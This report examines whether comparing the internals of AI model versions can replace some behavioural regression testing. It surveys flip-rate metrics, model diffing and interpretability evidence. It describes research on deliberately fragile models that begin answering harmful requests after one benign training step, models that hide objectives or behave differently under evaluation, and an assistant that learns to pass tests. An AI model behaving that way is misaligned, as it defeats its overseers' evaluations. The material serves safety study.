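# Can comparing the internals of AI model versions replace part of behavioural testing after a modification?

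## How AI models are modified and retested

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until a developer changes them. Developers often train a finished model further on new data, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, correct single facts in it, combine it with other models, or replace it with a successor. Any of these steps can break something that worked before, so after each one someone has to decide which tests to run again.

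Nearly all such tests are behavioural tests, which measure only what a model outputs or does on chosen inputs. A large set of tests takes time and money to run, and it covers only the inputs its makers thought of. A developer who has the weights of both versions can also feed them the same inputs and compare what happens inside them. If the internals have barely changed, some of the tests may be unnecessary. In this report, the predecessor is the version already tested, and the modified model is the version made from it or released after it in the same family. A regression is anything the predecessor did acceptably that the modified model does worse.

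### What developers change

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as exercises in one programming language. Reinforcement learning also continues the training, but uses scores instead of worked examples. The model produces attempts, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Weight editing applies a calculated change to a small part of the network that should alter one association, such as the name of a country's prime minister, and leave everything else alone.

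Merging combines the weights of several models without using their training data. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a merging method called TIES, in which the developer first resets the weights that fine-tuning barely changed, then resolves conflicts where fine-tuning raised a weight in one model and lowered it in another, and finally merges only the values that agree in direction. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses precision. Distillation also produces a cheaper model, by training a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A new release in the same family can involve several of these operations or a fresh training run, and customers often do not learn which.

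How easily the internals of two model versions can be compared depends largely on how much the versions still share. After a weight edit, every weight in the modified model has a counterpart in the predecessor, so one set of weights can be subtracted from the other. There may be no such pairing if the model was distilled into a smaller network.

Some changes leave the model's weights unchanged. A product built on a model usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), tools the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator, and retrieval, which fetches documents and inserts them into the input. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists new model versions, prompt templates, retrieval pipelines and document collections as causes of unstable behaviour, all of which can take effect without any visible change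 to the host application's code.

Changing only the prompt can change which questions a model answers correctly. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had one model rewrite the instructions given to another, whose weights stayed fixed. On 393 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 31 correct answers under the rewritten prompts and lost 23, for a net gain of eight. On a set of 49 legal questions, it gained eight and lost nine. Each question was marked right or wrong only once per prompt, so some of these changes may be noise. Still, a developer who compared only the weights would have found no difference. Comparing internal activity would show one, because activity depends on the whole input, including the prompt, but that would compare two inputs to one model rather than two versions of it.

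### How a regression suite works

Regression testing is a software engineering practice in which developers rerun existing tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. To test an AI model this way, the developer freezes a suite, which is a fixed list of inputs with a rule for scoring each output, and stores the predecessor's answers. Freezing the suite ensures that differences between runs don't come from different questions. The modified model then answers the same inputs, and a script compares the two sets of answers item by item. If the losses exceed a set limit, the developer stops the release.

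Developers most readily skip the item-by-item comparison, because average accuracy is much easier to report. If the predecessor gets 800 of a suite's 1,000 items right and the modified model gets 820, the averages don't show whether the modified model fails items that its predecessor got right.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
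| Predecessor wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises by two points, from 800 to 820 correct answers out of 1,000, so the update passes a rule that accuracy must not fall. But 140 items changed between right and wrong, and 60 of them are negative flips, which the old model got right and the modified model gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. Here that is 60/800, or 7.5%.

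*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which set out the measure for image classifiers, instead divides by all test items, giving 60/1,000, or 6%. With a release limit of 7%, this update would pass under that definition but fail under the first, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) reports the complement of the first ratio, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 740/800, or 92.5%. It also reports the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too, here 120/180, so a third of the new model's errors are ones users have not met before.

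Yan and colleagues also offer a relative flip rate that allows for differences in accuracy. They divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models erred independently, which is the old model's accuracy multiplied by the new model's error rate. In the example, the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.18, or 14.4%. The actual rate of 6% is about two fifths of that, so the models agree far more than they would by chance, although 60 answers still broke.

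### Where the measure came from

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) applied the software notion of compatibility to people who act on a classifier's advice. It defines an update as compatible with a user if the new version recommends the right action on every input where the user trusts the system and the old version recommended the right action. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) credits 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues with introducing the term in this setting.

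Two papers from Amazon's cloud division then turned the concern into a research programme on regression-free updates. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier, ResNet-152, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the validation images, which implies a flip rate of about 5.2% if gains and losses balance. The same group also cut the flip rate between two training runs of a smaller network from 6.44% to 2.35%, with almost no change in the error rate, by penalising departures from the old model, most heavily where it had been right.

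Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language models. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on standard text-classification tasks and then updated it in several ways. Changing only the random seed produced negative flip rates between 2.3% and 4.2% on the four tasks in their main comparison. Moving to the larger version of BERT raised accuracy on one task by 0.35 points but turned 2.82% of the items from right to wrong, eight times the gain. The seed result suggests that an update can look minor on paper and still cause many regressions.

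### Telling a real flip from noise

Unlike the classifiers, most present-day language models choose each next word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A single answer that changes after a modification may therefore be due to chance.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how badly single answers mislead when comparing model versions. He put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two 8-billion-parameter models from Meta, ten times each, to find the questions on which performance had changed by more than run-to-run noise. Accuracy rose 1.6 points, with reliable improvement on 11.0% of questions and reliable deterioration on 10.3%. He then scored both models in the usual way, with one answer per question and the randomness switched off. This method showed a change on 329 questions, including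 83 that had not reliably changed over ten runs, and missed 179 (42%) of the 425 that had.

The best current evidence on commercial models is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They sent 900 public test items in knowledge, mathematics and instruction following to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fifty times per item per model. They counted an item as regressed only if its chance of a correct answer had fallen by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. To check the procedure, they shuffled the version labels a thousand times, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no spurious changes.

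In every combination of update and benchmark, some items improved and others regressed. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, mathematics scores rose 7.3 points while 6.0% of items regressed, and instruction following rose 1.9 points while 8.3% regressed. In the six combinations where the average improved, a check of the average alone would have accepted updates that broke between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores could still rise or fall, so these rates don't generalise to arbitrary workloads. Fewer items would regress on easier tests, where all versions nearly always succeed.

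The instruction-following results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that allowed differences in format. Those differences would break a program that parses the output, though a human reader might not notice them.

Models used as judges behave similarly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that rate how well a document answers a query, and counted the cases where an older version matched the human rating and a newer one did not. It rejects the common assumption that a new version can simply replace the old one, though it found that minor updates within one generation can be more stable.

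All this makes careful retesting laborious. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 model responses to 900 items, covering three versions and three kinds of task. This workload is much of the reason for wanting a method that takes less work.

### Two testing tools, and what they found

Abbassi and colleagues built ReCatcher to compare a Python-writing model in use with a possible replacement on logical correctness, static code quality, and execution time and memory. Each model writes ten programs per task. ReCatcher checks correctness with unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and check the results. It uses standard code checkers to look for syntax errors, missing imports, duplication and confusing names. If both models solved the task, it also times their programs.

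They applied it to three kinds of update:

| Update | Benchmark | Change in correctness | Largest loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on exercises in Kotlin, another language | HumanEval+ | +1.95 points | syntax errors, 12.93 points worse |
| CodeLlama merged with the general-purpose Llama 2 | HumanEval+ | −18.72 points | syntax errors, 9.02 points worse |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | −12.19 points | missing imports or declarations, 51.64 points worse |
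| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | +3.48 points | slower programs on 80.49% of tasks |

The last figure counts the tasks on which the smaller model's programs ran significantly slower, not how much slower they ran. Whether a modification appears to improve or harm a model can also depend on the test suite. The merged CodeLlama lost 18.72 points of correctness on the algorithmic puzzles of HumanEval+ but gained 6.71 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks resemble everyday programming.

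ReCatcher handles only Python, and the open models in the study are old and have about seven billion parameters. A more serious limit for this report is that ReCatcher measures correctness as the difference between two averages. The 1.95-point gain after fine-tuning could therefore hide many negative flips, where the model fails tasks it used to pass, as long as larger gains offset them.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that checks text classifiers for regressions using metamorphic testing. The tester alters an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then checks whether the model's prediction matches. For example, adding extra spaces should not change the label, while inserting "not" should reverse a film review's sentiment. The tool generates the pairs of original and altered inputs once, keeps them fixed, and stores the accepted version's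 predictions. It then compares how often the accepted version and a candidate pass, using only pairs whose original input both versions classify correctly. If the pass rate drops past a set threshold, the tool flags a regression, and it blocks the release if the drop is in a type of test the user marked as critical.

In a pilot, Hossain and colleagues took a BERT-type classifier through retraining, then distillation, then 8-bit quantisation. They applied nine test profiles to each of the three transitions, producing 27 reports with 16 flagged regressions, 11 of them blocking. In one case, retraining raised accuracy on the original sentence pairs from 46% to 73% but lowered the pass rate on copies with stray spaces from 69% to 45%. Distillation caused the most flags, and quantisation caused only one.

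I would not read much into that ranking of update types, tempting as it is.

The evidence comes from one chain of small classifiers, in which the quantised model is derived from the distilled one. The number of flags depends on the threshold the user sets. The tool checks only inputs that both versions get right, so it does not count ordinary negative flips on the original inputs.

### What there is to compare inside a model

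A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them with its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and the pattern they form for a given input is the model's representation of that input. The model computes new activations for each input using the same weights.

In a large language model, one layer typically produces thousands of activations for each word or word fragment, and a single activation seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of activations that rise and fall together. A latent is a learned direction meant to stand for one concept, such as French text or a request for medical advice. Researchers often find latents by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few latents. The label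 on a latent is an interpretation that can be wrong, so somebody has to check it.

Comparing the internals of model versions requires white-box access, which covers the weights and activations as well as the inputs and outputs. Customers using a commercial interface get black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Sheng and Lu tested whether internal and other signals can predict negative flips, so they could only use models with published weights. Xu and Wu could count the regressions in GPT-5.6 Sol but could not examine its internals. Internal comparison is therefore available only to the developer, users of open-weight models, and outside auditors to whom the developer grants access.

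Two versions of a model can be hard to compare even with white-box access. One simple measure is the angle between the two models' final-layer activation vectors on the same text, which can be computed only if both vectors have the same number of values. Sheng and Lu could compute it for only three of their five main update pairs.

### What "replacing" a test can mean

In the strongest sense, replacing part of behavioural testing means that a developer who compares internals and finds little change skips tests they would otherwise have run. The comparison then has to support the claim that nothing in the untested area got worse, and if that claim is false, no later step in the process will correct it. The check's sensitivity, the share of harmful changes it flags, therefore matters most. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless modifications it flags, determines whether it saves any work.

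Abbassi and colleagues provide limited evidence that substitutes for tests can mislead, though their substitute did not examine model internals. They asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether programs were correct and checked its verdicts against unit tests. It was right 80% of the time but caught only 40% of the faulty programs, and its verdicts indicated a regression of 3.01 points where the tests had found an improvement of 1.95. Legal and company rules on retesting are also most restrictive when a developer wants to skip a test, since they may require it whatever the developer believes about the internals.

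A comparison could instead help developers choose which tests to run, or which to run first. They already do this by simpler methods. Alteron has a quick profile that samples a few examples for each proposed code change and a full profile for releases. Abbassi and colleagues advise testing correctness, syntax and import errors, and execution time first, because those regressed most in their study. Internal comparison is useful here only if it chooses tests better than these simpler methods do. A poor choice causes only some delay if the full suite still runs before release, but if the full suite never runs, the tests that weren't chosen are skipped entirely.

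Comparing internals can also supplement behavioural tests without replacing any. The developer runs the whole test suite and also searches the model's internals for changes the suite would not reveal, such as a behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody thought to include. This adds some work, but the search can be much less thorough than one used to replace tests. A single confirmed discovery is useful even if the search misses a great deal, whereas a developer who skips tests relies on the search to miss nothing important.

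## The case for letting internal comparison replace some tests

When a colleague changes a program, programmers usually read only the diff, a list of the lines added, removed or altered, and treat the rest as already reviewed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic hope that developers could do the same with AI models and "review the safety of models by focusing on how it has changed" since the last deployed version. They trace this idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah. Olah also presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Researchers now call it model diffing, which means finding and interpreting the differences between two related models.

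The fullest early account is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), which Evan Hubinger warns is his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks that with enough work, researchers could translate a neural network into human-readable code, though it might be as long as the entire Linux kernel. Rereading that much code after every update would be impractical, so reviewers would want to read only the changes. Hubinger describes model diffing as a comparison in terms of high-level concepts. For example, a reviewer might learn that an update had weakened the model's notion of a dangerous request, rather than just that billions of weights had changed.

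The Clarity team wanted interpretability tools that would catch problems reliably, and it measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. A colleague then tries to work out what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the network's errors. A developer checking an update has an easier job, because the colleague receives only the altered network while the developer also has the previous version.

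Lindsey and colleagues, like Hubinger, want to direct a safety review to the places where something changed. Neither asks developers to run fewer tests. Skipping tests on that basis needs further argument, and the most developed precedent for it comes from ordinary software.

### How software testers skip tests safely

Rerunning every test after each change takes a lot of time and computing in software projects too. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites an analysis of 13,961 sets of code changes in which only about 8% to 17% of the tests were relevant to a typical change. Regression test selection tries to run only those tests. *When Automated Program Repair Meets Regression Testing* (2021) explains the intuition that a test the change does not affect will have the same result before and after. A selection technique is considered safe if it picks every test the change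 may affect, since an affected test it left out might have exposed a bug.

In 1997, Rothermel and Harrold's *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* showed how to choose which tests to rerun after a program changes, using control flow graphs, which map the order in which a program's statements can run. Their algorithms build a graph for the old program and another for the new, compare them, and select the tests that execute changed code. They proved a guarantee for the selection under certain conditions. The other tests can be skipped because a test that never reaches a changed statement runs the same instructions as before, so its result cannot differ unless something outside the code has changed.

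The savings can be large. Wang and colleagues built a test selector for Python and tried it on 500 code changes from ten projects. On average it skipped 69.9% of the test files and cut total testing time by 45.6%. It selected every affected test for all but two of the changes. Jones (2016), in *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada*, applied safe selection to software whose failure could be serious. It reduced the number of test cases executed by 97% on a server that translates website names into network addresses, though this is only one example and Jones worked for the company that sells the tool. Even so, careful engineers omit most of a test suite when they can show that the omitted tests have nothing to do with the change.

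Safe selection also deliberately includes tests whose output may not change. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) distinguishes tests that reach a modification from those that reveal it by producing a different output. A developer would ideally run only the revealing tests, but cannot know which ones they are without running them. Safe selection therefore runs every test that reaches the change, and saves work only because most tests in a large program don't reach it.

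### Why the analogy is strained

Most tests of a neural network use the changed weights. Fine-tuning can change every weight, and every input uses most of them. Some large models send each word fragment through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, but every fragment still passes through the shared layers and the component that chooses the sub-networks. Even when an edit changes weights in only one layer, every input passes through that layer. A rule that selected every test using a changed weight would therefore select the whole suite.

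Software has a milder version of this problem. When one Python file imports another, the computer runs the second file's top-level code, whether or not the importing test needs it. Wang and colleagues point out that methods that only track which code was executed must therefore rerun most tests when such code changes. The improvement they report implies that a safe method that tracked dependencies file by file skipped only about 7% of test files. Their own selector skipped more than nine times as many because it tracked individual functions and variables. Both methods were applied to the same programs and tests, so the difference came entirely from tracking dependencies in finer detail.

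*Fine-Grained Assertion-Based Test Selection* (2024) contains a closer parallel from the programming language Java, in which people write source code and the machine runs bytecode. Upgrading to a new Java version changes the bytecode completely even if nobody has edited the source. A tool that chooses tests by comparing bytecode then selects the entire suite, while one that compares source code selects none. Fine-tuned weights are like the bytecode, in that nearly every number may be different although only a few of the model's behaviours have changed.

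Unlike a Java developer, researchers comparing neural networks have no human-written source code, so they have to infer an equivalent from the model's activations. Even in the Java case, selecting no tests is right only if the new version of Java runs old source code exactly as the old version did, and comparing the source code cannot establish that.

### The reply from activation space

Supporters of model diffing answer that the change in a model's concepts may be small and readable, however much its weights changed. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reason that fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be "limited in scope". Studying those effects could then be easier than explaining a whole model.

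Lindsey and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model still mostly work on its fine-tuned versions. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Of a million latents in the middle layer, between four and five thousand belonged only to the base model and a similar number only to the fine-tuned one. The two models shared the other 99%, and nearly all of the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both.

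If that picture held generally, a developer could imitate safe test selection. They would run both models on the suite's inputs, together with the predecessor's stored answers, and note which items activated a changed latent. Only those items would need fresh answers and scoring. A language model can process a given text in one pass but needs a separate pass for each word fragment it writes, so this screening would take much less compute than collecting fifty new answers per item, as Xu and Wu did. Lindsey and colleagues did not try such a procedure, and their results fall well short of showing that it would work.

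Lindsey and colleagues call their results very preliminary, and they could not immediately interpret most of the latents that belonged to only one model. A few thousand of the shared latents had little or no alignment between the two models. They suspect that these are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, and a reviewer would have to count them as changes too. A change in 1% of latents also doesn't imply a change in 1% of behaviour, because one latent that governs whether the model refuses a request could affect hundreds of test items. Minder and colleagues concede that there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what a model could already do.

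In a conventional program, a test that avoids the changed code is guaranteed to run exactly the old instructions. Models offer no such guarantee, because a test item that activates no changed latent still runs through altered weights, and its answer may change for reasons that the latents do not capture. A developer would have to measure how strongly the answers to such items tend to stay the same, and rely on that tendency instead.

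### Behavioural tests as weak evidence

Internal comparison, though imperfect, may still be worth using if behavioural testing is imperfect too. Several recent papers argue that it is, and their most striking result is a theorem about model updates.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, begin with a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned, in their sense, if it produces none of these pairs. They then consider a single training step on some update data, which may be entirely harmless. Under mild technical conditions, and for any choice of forbidden pairs and update data, they prove two things:

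- A model's being aligned before the step does not imply that it will be aligned afterwards.
- No black-box evaluation of the model before the step, even with unlimited questions, can certify that it will stay aligned.

Two versions of a model can give identical outputs but respond differently to further training, because many different sets of weights compute the same function and training acts on the weights. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two versions. But a training step moves each weight in proportion to the size of the other. For a small step, the change in output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in one version and about 100 in the other. The same step on the same data therefore changes the second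 version's output about fifty times as much. Larger networks have far more ways to compute the same function with different weights, and Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden answers that can appear after one step can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

Researchers deliberately made fragile versions of two small open language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. These versions passed tests of safety, honesty and privacy about as well as the originals. The researchers then gave every version one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The originals hardly changed, but the fragile versions began to answer harmful requests, give false answers and reveal information they were supposed to have forgotten. On one set of harmful requests, the fragile Llama model's share of safe answers fell from 95% to under 9%. A step on school mathematics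 problems had much weaker effects, so the content of the update mattered.

Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose. They do not claim that normal training produces such fragility, and they leave open how often anything similar occurs, though they think milder forms might.

Bakman and colleagues conclude that the field needs white-box evaluation, and people who favour internal comparison can fairly cite them. But the theorem concerns the predecessor's record, and the failures in the experiments came to light when the researchers reran ordinary behavioural tests after the update. The result therefore supports retesting at least as much as it supports looking inside. It also means that anyone who wants to skip a test needs stronger evidence, because the predecessor's clean record can't justify skipping it by itself. Bakman and colleagues did not check whether comparing internals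 would have caught their fragile models after the update. A single training step is about as small a modification as a developer can make, so a method that measured only how far the weights had moved could easily have passed it.

### What passing a test establishes

Two models could behave identically throughout an evaluation and differ outside it if the behaviour of one depends on a cue that is more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as the formal phrasing of benchmark questions. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions about how flexible models are and what evaluators can observe, a finite evaluation cannot distinguish a model that passes from the other models that would also have passed.

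The definition also covers a model that has overfitted to the wording of safety tests, so his argument does not require a model that intends to deceive anyone. He says testing can find concrete failures and bound a model's behaviour under the tested conditions, but that going further requires information beyond inputs and outputs.

An update can cause a regression that doesn't show up on the test items. For example, the modified model might still refuse a dangerous request in the suite's wording but now accept it in casual wording. An internal comparison gives more information per input than behavioural testing, so it could reveal this change if the altered mechanism is partly active on the suite's inputs. But comparing activations also requires choosing a finite set of inputs, and the comparison will miss an altered mechanism that is inactive on all of them.

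Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could count as evaluation in its own right, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their reason is that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle shortcuts, and telling them apart requires examining their mechanisms.

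Those conditions are demanding. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that becomes active when a sentence mentions a male doctor. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, that data can't show whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", which determines whether the model is biased. They also cite a refusal latent that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A developer's claim that an update left refusals intact would likewise need to hold on other kinds of text and predict how the modified model will respond to new requests. Checking such a prediction requires a behavioural test, though perhaps a much smaller one than the full suite.

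### Where behavioural evidence is weakest

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base a proposal on these doubts in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks for AI and argue that many now presume evidence that something, such as a hidden objective, is absent. Behavioural tests cannot supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

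Seth and Sankarapu do not extend this criticism to all tests. They rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, but insufficient for claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. This limits how much work their argument can save a developer. Most of the regression tests described so far check whether a model still solves a mathematics problem, writes a working program or follows an instruction, and for these the output is what the developer wants to know about. The tests they consider weak are a different and probably much smaller part of the workload, where examining the internals would mainly improve the evidence rather than reduce the number of tests.

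In their proposed pilot, a developer claiming that a model reliably refuses some kind of request would submit the usual refusal rates along with three kinds of internal evidence. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would show that the model internally recognises the request. Activation patching, in which researchers change chosen activations to see what depends on them, would identify the components responsible for refusing. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show that the mechanism appeared during that training. An independent verifier would then try to reproduce all three results.

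The before-and-after comparison is the part closest to model diffing, but it is meant to show that training created a mechanism, whereas a developer checking an update needs to know that the mechanism survived. It also requires access to the base model, which Seth and Sankarapu describe as aspirational under the secure conditions they have in mind. They say that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They would substantially revise their view if, among other things, pilots showed that internal evidence separates aligned from misaligned models no better than well-designed behavioural tests do.

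### Updates that come too often to test

The remaining argument is that behavioural testing requires many responses for each version. This argument gets stronger as updates become more frequent. At Xu and Wu's rate of 45,000 responses per version, a developer who released a new version every week would need about 2.3 million responses a year.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw a safety opportunity in deploying successive checkpoints, the saved snapshots of a single training run, as "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" instead of making infrequent major upgrades (quoted in Willison, 2023). Small steps suit model diffing because there should be less to explain in each comparison, but they are a poor fit for full retesting, since the suite takes the same resources to run however little has changed.

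Fifty updates could each look negligible but together produce a very different model. So a developer using internal comparison would need to compare each new version with the last fully tested version, not only with its immediate predecessor.

The case is strongest for a model that keeps learning while people use it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users often push back when the assistant refuses something, and many of them have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody attacked it or decided on the change. Evaluators tested a version that is no longer in use, so their results become less reliable over time, which the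 post calls "a half-life". Constant retesting might not help, because the test sessions could become training data and teach the model to pass tests.

Oxford AIGI suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour are still in place, an approach it calls "differential interpretability". If researchers had identified, say, the fifty latents that implement refusal, they could check those fifty instead of sampling from an enormous space of possible prompts. They could repeat the check after every batch of updates, whereas running a behavioural evaluation that often would be too expensive. They might also get an early warning, since a mechanism could deteriorate considerably while the model still passed most of its tests.

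This is the closest any of these works comes to replacing behavioural checks with internal ones, and it is explicitly a hope. Oxford AIGI says the tools do not exist yet, that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and may be some way off, and that internal monitoring would complement behavioural testing. The fifty latents would also have to keep their meaning through thousands of updates, and a list drawn up beforehand would not include a harmful mechanism the model picked up during deployment.

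The post also suggests drift bounds, which are closer to a working rule. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The developer would run no further tests unless the model exceeded that distance, which would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The rule needs a measure of distance that increases when behaviour gets worse, and Oxford AIGI does not specify one.

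## The case for keeping the behavioural tests

Many researchers would keep the whole behavioural suite, partly because they have not agreed on a distance measure for drift bounds. Some of these researchers still want developers to compare internals at every update, to decide where to test more thoroughly and to explain test results, but never to justify skipping a test. Others see little need to compare internals, because behaviour is what matters to users and developers can compare it directly.

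### Measuring behaviour first

In *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for using internal comparison as a guide. They argue that explaining one model at a time cannot show what an update changed, so researchers should explain the difference between two versions. Their framework begins with a behavioural test. The developer chooses a behaviour, a metric for it and a threshold that suits the application. If the metric changes by more than the threshold between versions, a behavioural shift has occurred, and the developer starts looking for an explanation.

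Their example is a medical chatbot that should tell users with urgent symptoms to get help immediately. The original model does this 80% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on medical knowledge does it 90% of the time, but the fine-tuned version's rate falls to 20% when a prompt asks it to reason step by step. With a threshold of 50 points, the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift. The developer could then compare how much each word of a prompt contributed to the answer before and after the shift, and might find that "chest pain" now contributes less and "mild" more.

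Under this procedure, a developer still has to measure a behaviour to conclude that it is unchanged. Setting the threshold also requires a judgement about patients, which measuring activations cannot provide. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, a fall from 90% to 45% would pass, and a hospital might well refuse to accept that.

Ciaperoni and colleagues want companies to make comparative audits a condition of release for major updates in high-stakes uses. Each audit would add work to a release, since it would require a short report on how behaviour changed, where in the model the changes seem to arise, and what remains uncertain. They also argue that evaluation alone is not enough, because it detects a shift only after it has happened and gives little help in preventing the next one.

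### What a comparison has to control for

Ciaperoni and colleagues' framework lists ten desirable properties of such comparisons, as guiding principles rather than strict requirements. The most basic is matched inputs, meaning that both versions should process the same prompts under the same settings. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures differences between the prompts. A developer who uses probes should train the same kind of probe in the same way on both versions.

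Matching makes two measurements comparable, but it does not ensure that they measure the right thing. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe something that each family of methods can miss. Probes find only properties that somebody chose and labelled beforehand. Comparing the influence of input words can miss internal changes that do not affect that influence, and similarity scores can miss a change that is small but critical to behaviour. A comparison that finds no difference may therefore have measured the wrong thing, and testers cannot tell from the result alone whether it did.

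When a comparison finds a difference, the developer needs to know whether it matters. Further training tends to move activations whether or not behaviour changes, so the framework calls for placebo controls to separate the change of interest from ordinary training drift. A developer might train a second copy of the predecessor for equally long on bland text, confirm that its behaviour held steady, and record how far its activations moved. If the real update moved activations further than that, it would suggest that the update's content was responsible for the extra movement.

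An update that moves activations no further than the placebo did may still need behavioural tests, because a small internal change can have large effects, as with a latent that governs refusals. A developer who used the placebo as a threshold for skipping tests would also need behavioural tests to establish that the placebo was harmless, and more of them to show that the threshold held for other kinds of update.

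### From a difference to a cause

An internal difference that remains after these controls may explain why behaviour changed, but that still has to be tested. Ciaperoni and colleagues would test it by activation patching in both directions. If the explanation is right, copying the predecessor's activations into the modified model should suppress the new behaviour, and copying the modified model's activations into the predecessor should produce it.

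They demonstrate part of this on Qwen2.5, a small open model with half a billion parameters, after fine-tuning had taught it to give harmful medical advice. On 15 prompts, the modified model and its predecessor had similar activations in the early layers and diverged in the last three of 24 layers, most in the third-to-last. Copying the predecessor's activations into the modified model at that layer made its answers more like the predecessor's.

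This is weak evidence. The copied activations replace most of what the modified model has computed, so its answers would probably move some way back towards the old ones wherever the change arose. Ciaperoni and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in meaning, not how safe they were. They mention the reverse patch as a possible further check, and the experiment includes no placebo.

A finding can also pass several causal checks and still be wrong about what a component does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one model, removing five heads damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than it damaged other tasks. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's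 original activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A reader could easily conclude from these results that this head specifies which operation the model should perform.

Quirke then copied the activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activation carried the instruction to add, the model should have moved towards the addition answer. That answer's score rose, but copying the activation between prompts asking for the same operation, as a control, produced a slightly larger rise. The activation was carrying general context from the prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and he does not rule out that another component carries such an instruction. Still, a developer who relied on a probe and a removal experiment to report that "the refusal mechanism survived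 the update" could be describing something other than refusal.

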